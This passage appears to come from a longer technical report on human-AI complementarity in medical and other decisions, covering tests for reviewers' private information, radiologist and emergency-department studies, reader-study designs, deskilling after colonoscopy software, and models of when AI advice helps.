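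In the notation, u is worthless if it adds nothing about the label once x is known:

P(y = 1 | x, u) = P(y = 1 | x)

An ideal model's score s equals the right-hand side. With its threshold at c0 / (c0 + c1), this model has the lowest risk of any rule based on x. When the equation holds, no rule based on x and u together has a lower risk, so a reviewer can at best match the model, and complementarity with it is impossible.

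When the two sides differ, the reviewer has private information. That information can lower risk only if it changes a decision. If u raises the probability of disease from 5% to 10% and the threshold is one half, the best decision is 0 either way.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in the 1950s. A formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Here x is whatever the formula uses, such as his age and habits, and u is the broken leg. P(y = 1 | x) may be 0.9 while P(y = 1 | x, u) is close to 0.

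A reviewer doesn't need past data on professors with broken legs to make this correction. The formula probably couldn't learn it from past data, because few professors in any sample will have had a broken leg. But a reviewer who gives minor problems, such as a headache, the same weight as a broken leg will overrule the formula too often and do worse than the formula alone.

Private information also makes a reviewer harder to advise. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) studies a machine that learns which of N ways of advising a person works best over T cases. If the person has private information, the machine's total shortfall in the worst case is at least proportional to √(N · T). If both see the same evidence and know each other's possible rules, they can achieve a shortfall that grows with N only as √(ln N).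 For N = 1,000, √(ln N) is about 2.6, while √N is about 32.

### Other reasons a reviewer may do better

A reviewer can beat a model even if the reviewer has no private information. The table lists two other explanations for the reviewer's advantage and what would remove it in each case.

| Source of the advantage | In the notation | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | P(y = 1 given x and u) differs from P(y = 1 given x) | Adding u to the model's input |
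| A badly trained model | s differs from P(y = 1 given x) | Better training on the same x |
| Different error costs | t doesn't suit the c0 and c1 used to judge the decisions | Changing t |

In the invented example of 1,000 cases, the model makes more errors than the reviewer but fewer misses, so changing the model's threshold alone might remove the reviewer's lead.

Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022) list further differences in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*. People draw on a lifetime of experience in other areas and on beliefs about cause and effect. They may also have aims that c0 and c1 leave out, such as a banker's wish to keep a good relationship with a client. A banker who approves a risky loan for that reason may know no more than the model about the risk of default.

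### Independent errors and shared errors

Many formal models assume conditional independence instead of specifying what the reviewer knows. This is convenient because a designer can then measure the reviewer and the classifier separately and multiply their likelihood ratios, as in the two-cutoff model.

However, if the reviewer is better than chance and conditional independence holds, the reviewer's judgement must add evidence to the model's output. A researcher who assumes conditional independence therefore can't use the result to show that the reviewer has something to add.

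The table below uses invented numbers to show how much depends on whether the reviewer knows anything the model does not. The reviewer is right on 80% of 1,000 cases and the model on 90%, and each errs equally often on positive and negative cases.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 780 |
| Only the reviewer wrong | 180 | 120 |
| Only the model wrong | 80 | 20 |
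| Both wrong | 20 | 80 |

A model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer working alone is wrong on 200. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of cases, so the reviewer could correct 80 of the model's 100 errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 8% of cases, and the reviewer could correct only 20. Separate accuracy tests would give the same results in both situations.

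Hard cases alone can produce this pattern. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 scans are misleading. The reviewer gets 160 of them wrong and the model gets 100 wrong. Their errors within this group are unrelated, so both are wrong on 80 scans. If the reviewer makes 40 more errors on the other 800 scans and the model makes none, the totals match the right-hand column.

Reading the same image is another common cause of shared errors, though the reviewer and the model may still use different evidence from it. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that algorithms can rely on fine patterns in an image that people can't see, so a model can have private information too.

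In the knee MRI study that Campagner and colleagues tabulate, the radiologist and the model would both have been wrong in about 73 decisions if their errors were unrelated. They were both wrong in 83, so their errors overlapped little more than they would have by chance. But the model was simulated, and its errors may have depended less on how hard a scan was to read than a real model's would.

### A test for private information

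Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test that doesn't require anyone to observe u. Their null hypothesis is that among cases with the same x, the expert's decision is unrelated to the correct label. The test has four steps:

1. Find pairs of cases with the same x, or as close to it as possible.
2. Add up the cost of the expert's errors on these cases.
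3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two decisions but leave the labels where they are. Then add up the cost again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times and find the share of shuffled datasets with a lower cost than the real one, breaking ties at random.

That share is approximately the p-value. If the expert knows nothing beyond x, the two decisions in a pair are interchangeable, so the real decisions should do no better than the shuffled ones. If the real decisions almost always do better, the expert is telling apart cases that look identical in the data.

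With yes-or-no decisions, a swap affects the cost only if both the decisions and the labels differ between the two cases. It then turns two right decisions into two wrong ones, or the reverse. One of the wrong decisions is always a miss and the other a false alarm, so the result doesn't depend on how much worse one error is than the other. The test can therefore distinguish private information from a difference in error costs.

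### What the emergency doctors knew

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient. The model was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine features, including blood test results, pulse and blood pressure. The label was 1 if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days.

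| Rule | Admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

The doctors appear to use information the model lacks, though a hospital that looked only at accuracy might conclude that they add nothing. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine features, the decisions and the outcomes both differed in 44. In 42 of these, the doctors had admitted the patient with the bad outcome and sent the other one home. Coin flips would have produced about 22. No model trained on only those nine features could have told the two patients in a pair apart.

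The result is specific to those nine features. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but are not included in the score. A model that also used a medication list might reduce the doctors' advantage, although some patients' records won't include their medication.

A more serious difficulty is that the decision may affect the label. Only an admitted patient can have an urgent procedure in hospital. If a patient is sent home and the bleeding stops by itself, the label is 0, even if admission would have led to a procedure and a label of 1. This would make the doctors look better informed than they were. Alur and colleagues reply that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure, and that the label also counts patients who are sent home and return. These facts reduce the problem but don't remove it, and the paper lists effects of decisions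 on outcomes among the limits of its method.

The test also needs cases that closely resemble each other, which are easy to find with nine simple features but not with X-rays. An alternative is to use the model's score in place of x and pair cases with similar scores. The test then shows whether the reviewer adds anything to that model. A positive result could mean that the reviewer has private information, or only that the model makes poor use of the image.

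### Cases that no model can tell apart

A later method from the same line of work, in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), replaces identical cases with cases that no feasible model can separate. The designer first chooses a class F of models, for example all decision trees up to a certain size. A group S of cases is indistinguishable if, within it, every model's predictions are almost unrelated to the label:

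| Cov( f(x), y | x in S ) | ≤ α for every f in F, where α is small

Within such a group, the models cannot improve the prediction any further. If the reviewer's decisions still predict the label there, the designer can use those decisions to split the group.

For example, suppose no feasible model can tell 200 patients apart, and 60 of them need treatment. Doctors would admit 100 of them, including 48 who need treatment, and send home the other 100, including 12 who need it. The risk is 30% for the whole group, but 48% for those the doctors would admit and 12% for those they would send home. If a miss is as bad as five false alarms, the risk threshold for admission is one sixth. Without the doctors, the best rule is to admit everyone, which produces 140 false alarms. Following the doctors produces 52 false alarms and 12 misses, which together are as bad as 112 false alarms.

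If the two errors are equally bad, the doctors' information is still real but no longer useful, because sending everyone home makes 60 errors and following the doctors makes 64. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) therefore aims to use human input only where it improves on every feasible algorithm.

The choice of F determines what a positive result means. If F contains only very simple models, an expert may beat them all by making better use of x. If F is rich enough to capture all the information x contains about the label, an expert who beats every model in F must know something that isn't in x. The designer can never be sure that F is rich enough, so whether the expert's advantage is attributed to private information or to a badly trained model depends partly on which models are available.

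### The radiologist experiment

Experimenters can also control what the reviewer knows. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first circulated in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, the X-ray with an AI's predictions, or all three. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was a 2019 image classifier that used only the X-ray, so in this experiment the history is part of u.

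In the largest part of the experiment, 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 under each of four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. A third group of 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The main results cover two findings, airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality. The correct label for each came from the average opinion of five chest specialists.

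The clinical history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the correct labels by 4.0%. The AI's predictions produced no significant improvement, although they moved the radiologists' probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's. One weakness of the history result is that the specialists who supplied the labels had also read the history. If it misled both groups in the same way, the radiologists' errors would count as improvements.

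The AI's predictions were good enough to help. The chance that it gave a random positive case a higher probability than a random negative one was 0.85, higher than for 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's predictions with those of radiologists who had the history but not the AI reached 0.88, so the radiologists had something to add to this AI. Some of it may have come from the X-ray itself, which a newer model might read better.

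The data also contradict conditional independence. Among cases with the same label, radiologists who hadn't seen the AI's prediction still gave higher probabilities when that prediction was higher.

### How the radiologists weighed the two sources

The average effect of the AI was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a finding a probability near zero, and worse when the probability was intermediate. They also did better with it when they were unsure themselves, and worse when they were already confident that a finding was absent. Overall, 48% of radiologists did better with the AI.

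To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of the weighted-evidence model:

aided log-odds = b · ℓ_A + d · (unaided log-odds)

The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight and their own evidence almost full weight. In the best-fitting version, ℓ_A is the AI's evidence taken alone, as if the radiologist had not looked at the same X-ray.

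Underweighting the AI can't alone explain the losses, because a radiologist who moved too little but in the right direction would still gain. Ignoring the overlap can send the radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding has a 30% chance of being present, and the AI gives a middling prediction. Taken alone, that prediction doubles the odds because it is higher than most patients get. But among patients whose X-rays look this suspicious to a radiologist, the same prediction may be low, in which case the radiologist should halve the odds. With the estimated weights, the radiologist goes from 30% to 36% when the right answer is 18%.

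The radiologists did something similar. When the AI's prediction was between 0.2 and 0.6, their probabilities were higher on average with the AI than without it, while an ideal reader's would have been lower. The evidence for this explanation is fairly strong, but Agarwal and colleagues didn't register the model fitting in advance. The evidence also depends on the radiologists' reported probabilities capturing what they saw in the X-ray.

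Given these errors, the best policy is close to deferral. Most cases should go to the AI alone or to an unaided radiologist, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Many more would go to aided radiologists if they correctly combined the prediction with their own information.

Radiologists' use of newer tools in practice doesn't settle whether they have private information. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists initially rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, but only 12% by the second year. Agreement rates can't show whether they learned to avoid mistaken rejections or stopped making useful corrections.

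### Designing a policy without modelling the reviewer

Agarwal and Moehring later worked with Wolitzky on a method that doesn't need weights like b and d. It uses a sufficient statistic, a measured quantity that contains all the information the designer needs to compare policies. The method allows for people who hold biased beliefs or try less hard when the AI is confident.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran an online fact-checking experiment for *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, more because they overrated their own evidence than because they underrated the AI. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and send uncertain cases to people, who would see its prediction.

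Almost all the benefit came from dividing up the cases, and showing people the AI's prediction on the uncertain ones added a negligible amount. The method also accurately predicted how well people would do under policies that hadn't been used to fit it. Many of the fitted models of h1 haven't been tested this stringently. Like the radiologist experiment, this one suggests that a reviewer's private information can be a good reason to keep the reviewer, even when there is no good reason to show them the model's output.

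### When nobody has checked the model

In the work discussed so far, someone had enough labels to learn how the reviewer's and the model's errors are related. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask what a person can safely do without enough labels. For example, a scientist can easily ask a language model to predict the results of many experiments, but running the experiments to check the predictions is expensive.

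Let θ be the true value, q_H the person's estimate and q_A the model's. The person knows how reliable q_H is and how q_A varies with q_H. They don't know Cov(q_A, θ), which measures how well the model's estimate tracks the true value, so they don't know how the two errors are correlated. They want a rule that is at least as good as their own estimate for every value of Cov(q_A, θ) they consider possible, and better for at least one. Such a rule guarantees augmentation but not complementarity.

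Byun and Wilder's rule adds a multiple b of the residual r, the part of q_A that can't be predicted from q_H:

estimate = q_H + b · r

Let δ be the lowest possible value of Cov(q_A, θ) and γ the highest possible covariance between the two errors. If q_H is scaled so that it is the best estimate the person can make alone, a suitable positive b exists exactly when

γ < δ · Var(q_H | θ) / Var(q_H)

Because Cov(q_A, q_H) is known, this simplifies to

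δ > Cov(q_A, q_H)

The person must be sure that the model's estimate varies more closely with the truth than with their own estimate. Otherwise, the model may only reproduce the person's mistakes. It would be enough for the two estimates to be independent given the truth, provided the model's estimate has some known relation to the truth.

Suppose both estimates have a variance of 1, their covariance is 0.5, and the person's mean squared error is 1. If the person knows only that Cov(q_A, θ) is at least 0.3, no rule is guaranteed to reduce their error. If they know it is at least 0.6, they can guarantee a 1.3% reduction. If they knew it was exactly 1, they could reduce their error by 33%, so a sample of checked predictions may help far more than a cautious rule.

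The same condition works for yes-or-no decisions. The joint rule then overrules the person only when that is an improvement under every possibility they haven't ruled out. This doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues' theorem, because the person here knows much more about how the two sources are related than the theorem assumes.

Byun and Wilder also measured how strongly the errors of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since replaced, correlate with human errors. The correlation was 0.96 on a set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiments. The first figure may partly reflect how errors are scored. Two people who answer close to 0.5 on every yes-or-no question will both be too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't, so their errors will be strongly correlated even if their forecasts are unrelated.

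Asking the model to reason against the obvious answer reduced the correlation to 0.50 on the forecasting questions and −0.34 on the experiments. No other prompt made it negative on either dataset. With this prompt, the combined estimate on the experiments had about 6% less squared error than the best estimate from the human forecasts alone.

### Settling the question in one workplace

A hospital could answer much of this with its own cases if reviewers recorded their decisions before seeing the model's output and the labels didn't depend on those decisions. It could then group cases with nearly the same score and check whether the reviewers' decisions predict the label within each group. In the emergency-department data, the test gave a p-value of 0.061 with 100 pairs of patients and 0.003 with 250 pairs, so a few hundred cases may be enough to detect an advantage of that size. If a smaller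 study found no advantage, that would be only weak evidence that there is none.

If the decisions do predict the label, the hospital should train the best model it can on everything in its records and repeat the check. If the reviewers' advantage disappears, it came from how the old model was trained or from inputs that model hadn't been given. If the advantage remains, the hospital can withhold the suspected evidence from some readings, as the radiologist experiment did with clinical histories, and see whether the reviewers get worse.

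The hospital also needs to know how much the advantage reduces risk. Using new cases and its own c0 and c1, it can compare the risk of the best rule based on the score alone with that of the best rule based on both the score and the reviewer's decision. If the difference is close to zero, the reviewer's decision adds little practical value to the model, even if the statistical test is positive.

Broken legs may be too rare to show up in any of these averages. If one case in 5,000 contains a decisive fact that the model can't see, a study of 500 cases will probably include no such case. The hospital can ask reviewers to write down the reason whenever they overrule the model, and check each kind of reason against later outcomes. This would take years for the rarest reasons, but it would also show how often reviewers see a broken leg where there isn't one.

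## Whether the two rules can be measured separately and stay the same

To find out what reviewers know that the model doesn't, a hospital needs a record of what they decide without the model's help. It can get this record in three ways, each of which measures something slightly different. The rules it measures this year also may not describe its reviewers next year, after they have worked on thousands more cases with the model.

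Much of the evidence comes from radiology. Researchers there call the reviewer a reader, a decision made without the software an unaided reading, and a decision made with it an aided reading.

### Three ways to record an unaided decision

In the human-first protocol, which radiology researchers call sequential reading, the reviewer answers both before and after seeing the output. In a cross-over study, the same reviewers judge the same cases in two sessions weeks apart, seeing the output in only one. In a parallel-group study, researchers randomly choose which reviewers see the output.

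| Design | What it estimates | What can bias it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-first | How much a reviewer's recorded answer improves after a second look with the output | Less effort on the first answer, extra time, reluctance to change a recorded answer |
| Cross-over | The difference between h0 and h1 for the same people on the same cases | Memory of the cases or the output, practice, order of sessions |
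| Parallel groups | The difference between average h0 in one group and average h1 in another | Chance differences between the two groups of reviewers |

Researchers often use both of the first two. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance* covers 38 studies of software for chest X-rays and CT scans. In 20 of them, readers could see and change their unaided diagnosis. In 19, they had the software's help from the start and couldn't see their earlier unaided answer. (One study presumably did both.)

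### What the human-first protocol measures

The human-first protocol is cheap, and it pairs every unaided decision with an aided one in a single sitting. But the first answer comes from someone who knows that help is on its way. Let F be that first answer and S the answer after seeing the output. Let L be the answer the reviewer would give after a second look without any output. The measured gain then has three parts:

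R(F) − R(S) = [R(F) − R(h0)] + [R(h0) − R(L)] + [R(L) − R(S)]

The first part is the harm from trying less hard on the first answer, the second is the benefit of looking twice, and only the third comes from the output. The reviewer in the invented example makes 120 errors in 1,000 cases when expecting no help. Suppose that when help is coming, the same reviewer makes 130 errors in first answers, would make 114 after a second look without the output, and makes 96 after seeing the output. The study would report 34 fewer errors, but the output accounts for only 18 of them.

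The US Food and Drug Administration warns about both of the other parts in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance for makers of software that marks suspicious areas on scans. It calls the first problem "undercalling" the unaided reading. To address it, the agency suggests randomly selecting some cases to have only an unaided reading, and revealing which ones only after the reader has answered. A reader who knows that the first answer may be final has a reason to take it seriously.

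This remedy reduces undercalling but doesn't show how much remains, because readers give every first answer without knowing whether the output will follow. To measure what remains, researchers could tell readers beforehand, on a random half of the cases, that no output will follow. If their first answers are better on those cases, expecting help is lowering their effort on the others.

The first part can also be negative. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a mammography study, notes that readers who know they are being tested tend to be more alert and miss fewer cancers. This leaves fewer misses to correct, so the study may understate the software's benefit.

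### Reading the same cases twice

Even a perfect human-first study measures the aided rule only for people who have already committed to an answer. If a hospital plans to show the output as soon as a case opens, it needs an estimate of a different h1. The FDA therefore links the study design to the software's intended use. Its examples are sequential reading for software that serves as a second reader and cross-over reading for software that is on screen from the start.

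In the cross-over design, readers see half of the cases, group A, unaided in the first session and aided in the second. They see the other half, group B, in the opposite order. Let e0 and e1 be the unaided and aided error rates in the first session, and let practice lower both by s in the second. Averaged over both groups,

unaided error rate = e0 − s/2

aided error rate = e1 − s/2

Subtracting one from the other cancels the effect of practice but not the effect of remembering the output. If readers remember some of the marks they saw on group B, the error rate of their later unaided readings of those cases falls by a further amount r, and the measured gain becomes e0 − e1 − r/2. With error rates of 12% and 9.6% and an r of 2 percentage points, a true gain of 2.4 points would appear as 1.4. The first session alone still gives an unbiased estimate, because no reader has seen any case before,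 but it is less precise because it compares different cases.

The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that readers are less likely to remember the cases, but this gap doesn't correct for the order of the sessions. In *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, a study of colon CT scans, the inexperienced readers all read unaided first and aided two months later, so any effect of practice would count as a benefit of the software. For the experienced readers, the researchers randomised the order of both the reading conditions and the cases.

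Cross-over studies also cost more and add noise. *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection* describes the cross-over design as the one researchers consider most valid, and the sequential design as quicker and cheaper but possibly biased. The noise arises because readers, like the fingerprint examiners, don't always repeat their own decisions, so a decision may change between sessions for reasons unrelated to the output.

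### An experiment that compared the two

Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, tried both procedures with three radiologists and 500 breast ultrasound cases. The radiologists first rated each case unaided, then rated it again after seeing the software's assessment. At least four weeks later, they rated 450 of the cases with the assessment on screen from the start. The table shows the chance that a radiologist rated a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign lesion.

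| Radiologist | Unaided | Assessment after a first answer | Assessment from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| 2 | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.831 |
| 3 | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.799 |
| Average | 0.750 | 0.782 | 0.817 |

The average gain was twice as large when the radiologists saw the assessment from the start as when they saw it after giving a first answer. The gain was statistically significant for all three radiologists with the first procedure and for none with the second. The software alone scored 0.865, so neither procedure achieved complementarity.

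Barinov and colleagues suggest that radiologists who have already formed an opinion resist advice that contradicts it. They acknowledge that earlier comparisons found similar results with both designs, but argue that those comparisons mostly concerned software for finding abnormalities. Radiologists searching for abnormalities can add the software's findings to their own in either order, whereas the software's assessment of a single lesion either agrees with the radiologist's opinion or contradicts it.

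This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The study had only three radiologists, and all of them used the two procedures in the same order, so by the second session they had practised with the software on 500 cases and may have remembered some of them. Some of the researchers also worked for Koios Medical, a company that sells such software. In the second session, the radiologists rated 50 cases unaided again. Barinov and colleagues could have used these ratings to check whether practice alone had improved accuracy, though 50 cases is a small sample, but they used them to measure consistency instead. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking both times and 0 means unrelated rankings, the radiologists scored between 0.53 and 0.60.

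More recent studies have similar problems with order. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read chest X-rays unaided and then with detection software, and did the same a month later with the software tuned differently. The researchers randomised the order of the two versions but not of the cases, and they didn't adjust for repeated exposure. But the design gives two unaided readings of every X-ray, so it could show whether h0 had changed over the month.

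### Different reviewers in each condition

Assigning different people to each condition removes memory effects, and it removes undercalling because the unaided group never expects help. Health Imaging's *Missing the mark* reports an older experiment of this kind, in which observers searched images for targets. The group without software found 81% of the targets. The group with software found 97% of the targets the software marked but only 56% of those it didn't mark.

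The overall effect therefore depends on the share q of targets that the software marks. The aided group finds 0.97q + 0.56(1 − q) of them, which exceeds 0.81 only if q is above about 61%. This calculation treats the two percentages as fixed, but people would probably search unmarked areas more carefully if they knew the software missed many targets. It also assumes that the unmarked targets were no harder to find than the others.

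As with judges, the difficulty is finding enough reviewers. If reviewers' error rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points and each group has 20 people, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 1.3 points, however many cases each person reads. Studies in real clinics also take time. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, data collection for one mammography trial took more than seven years. Researchers also can't count all the misses in a clinic, because a missed cancer goes unnoticed until it causes symptoms or appears on a later scan.

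### Whether the unaided rule survives long use

All three designs treat h0 as existing before the study and measurable at any time. But regular use of a model may change how people work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a change at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date.

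The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, while doctors got used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without the software | 795 | 648 |
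| Found at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Average adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Found cancer | 6 | 8 |
| Median age of patients | 62 | 59 |
| Male patients | 38.0% | 45.4% |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The fall in the average number of adenomas wasn't statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed.

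The decline could reflect differences between the two groups of patients. Doctors find adenomas more often in men and in people over 60. The later group had a smaller share of people over 60, which would lower the detection rate, but a larger share of men, which would raise it. After adjusting for such differences, Budzyń and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high as before. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 0.73, so the adjustment made the estimated decline slightly larger. Unrecorded differences could still explain some or all of the decline.

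A detection rate also combines the share of patients who have an adenoma with the share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one, which is the doctor's sensitivity. If 40% of patients had an adenoma in both periods, the doctors' sensitivity fell from 71% to 56%. But if their sensitivity stayed at 71%, a fall in the share of patients with adenomas from 40% to under 32% would produce the same detection rates. The study can't separate these explanations because nobody knows which patients had adenomas that the doctors missed.

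Zhou (2025) raises further doubts in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology. It isn't clear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to a procedure without the software. Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. The overall detection rate of 25.7% was well below the US target of 35%, so the result may not apply to doctors who find more.

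Even if the decline is real, the doctors may have searched less carefully out of habit rather than lost skill. They still used the software on other days, so in McLaughlin and Spiess's terms, the study measured decisions when the software gives no recommendation, not the decisions of someone who has never had it. Zhou mentions an eye-tracking study in which people's gaze travelled less while they used detection software, which could be how such a habit forms. A test in which doctors had every reason to try hard would help distinguish the two explanations, because the decline would probably disappear unless they had lost skill.

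Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers on the Polish study, told Scientific American in 2026 that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that it has no established remedy. A stronger study would randomise doctors to work with or without the software for several months. Before and after that period, it would test both groups without the software on the same recorded procedures. If unaided performance fell more in the group that had used the software, differences between patients couldn't be the reason.

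### Which unaided rule to compare with

If long use changes h0, augmentation can be measured against the reviewer's unaided performance either before or after that use. If a year with the model raises the invented reviewer's unaided errors from 120 to 140, while the aided errors stay at 96, a trial run at that point would find that the model prevents 44 errors. That figure is right for a hospital deciding whether to switch the model off tomorrow. For a hospital deciding whether to buy it, the gain is still 24, and its reviewers will later make more errors than before when an outage forces them to work unaided.

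Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials of colonoscopy software may have overstated its benefit in this way. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used the software and 36.7% when they did not. She thinks the suggestion is hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had used such software before.

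Exposure could also improve h0. Budzyń and colleagues note that software might train clinicians, for example by repeatedly pointing out growths they would have missed. The unaided reviewer would then become more accurate but also more like the model. This similarity matters for conditional independence, which Campagner and colleagues link to an idealised setting where neither the person nor the algorithm has access to the other's output. Hiding the output on the current case doesn't recreate that setting if the reviewer has learned from thousands of earlier outputs.

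### Learning about the model, and model updates

The aided rule can change too. So far, h1 has depended on the case and the display. If reviewers learn as they go, it also depends on z, everything they have taken from earlier cases:

h1 = h1(x, u, a, z)

A reviewer who learns that the model often misreads blurred scans will start to overrule it on them, so a short trial would understate the long-run benefit.

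Reviewers' learned habits can lead to mistakes when the model changes. The table shows an invented hospital with 800 cases of type A and 200 of type B. The reviewers have learned to follow the old model on type A and ignore it on type B. On their own, they get 170 of the 200 type B cases right.

| | Type A right | Type B right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model alone | 760 | 100 | 860 |
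| Reviewers with the old model | 760 | 170 | 930 |
| New model alone | 752 | 190 | 942 |
| Reviewers with the new model, old habits | 752 | 170 | 922 |
| Reviewers with the new model, new habits | 752 | 190 | 942 |

The new model makes 82 fewer errors than the old one, but the reviewers make 8 more errors with it until they notice that it now handles type B well. If they rarely learn the correct labels, they may not notice for a long time. A fitted h1 would go wrong for the same reason. Deferral works better here because a designer can recalculate the routing from past cases before anyone uses the new model.

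To detect this problem, a hospital could give reviewers the update at different times, in random order. Those still using the old version would show what would have happened without the update.

### When positive cases become rarer or more common

A reviewer's rules also depend on the share of cases they expect to be positive. In the two-cutoff model, the best cutoff contains the term (1/d) · log((1 − p) / p), which rises as the share p of positive cases falls. The table gives the best single cutoff for an unaided reviewer with the same discriminability as before, d = 2.12, when both kinds of error are equally bad.

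| Expected share of positive cases | Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 86% | 86% |
| 20% | 0.65 | 66% | 96% |
| 5% | 1.39 | 37% | 99% |

Real reviewers probably adjust less than this, but the FDA warns about the same effect, which it calls context bias. Researchers often add positive cases to a reader study so that they need fewer cases overall. Readers who notice may change how they read, and the sensitivity and specificity from the study then won't apply in the clinic. Researchers could test for this by placing the same cases in two sets, one with many positives and one with few.

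A useful model can itself change the share of positive cases. Nishikawa, an imaging researcher quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS*, explains that in cancer screening, software raises the number of cancers found for only about a year, because afterwards there are fewer left to find. For a simple illustration, imagine that 100 new cancers become detectable each year and that unaided readers find half of those present. The total settles at 200 cancers present and 100 found each year. If the software raises the share found to 80%, the yearly counts are as follows:

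| Year | Cancers present | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 200 | 100 |
| First year | 200 | 160 |
| Second year | 140 | 112 |
| Third year | 128 | 102 |
| Eventually | 125 | 100 |

A hospital that compared only the number of cancers found before and several years after adopting the software would conclude that it has no effect, even though sensitivity has risen from 50% to 80% and readers find cancers earlier. Nishikawa recommends looking at the size and stage of the cancers. Reading each patient's scan with and without the software avoids the problem because it compares results for the same patients.

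### When constant advice wears out

Useful advice on one case may also make people less likely to follow it on the next. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model a person whose probability of following an AI, θ, changes after every decision. The AI never makes a mistake. The person alone is right with probability α, so with advice they are right with probability θ + (1 − θ) · α. After each case, θ changes at a rate η:

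- If the person got advice but would have been right anyway, θ falls to θ(1 − η).
- If the advice corrected an error, or the person ignored it and was wrong, θ rises to θ + (1 − θ)η.
- If there was no advice, θ stays the same after a right decision and rises in the same way after a wrong one.

When advice appears on every case, θ falls with probability α and rises with probability 1 − α. Its expected value on the next case is θ(1 − η) + (1 − α)η, which moves towards 1 − α over time. So a person who is right 88% of the time alone ends up following an infallible adviser only 12% of the time. They are then right on about 89% of cases, when always following the adviser would make them right on all of them.

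The AI can avoid this by staying silent when the person doesn't need help. Steyvers and Mayer treat the choice as a planning problem. The AI can't observe θ directly, so it infers θ from the person's decisions and weighs the benefit of advice now against the loss of attention later. In their simulation, the person is always right on familiar cases and right 30% of the time on unfamiliar ones, and the two kinds alternate in blocks of 20. Over 100 cases, the person was right 91% of the time with planned advice, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. When the kind of case changed at random, the figures were 86.6%, 83.6% and 65.1%. If the person was right on only 80% of familiar cases, the best plan was to advise every time.

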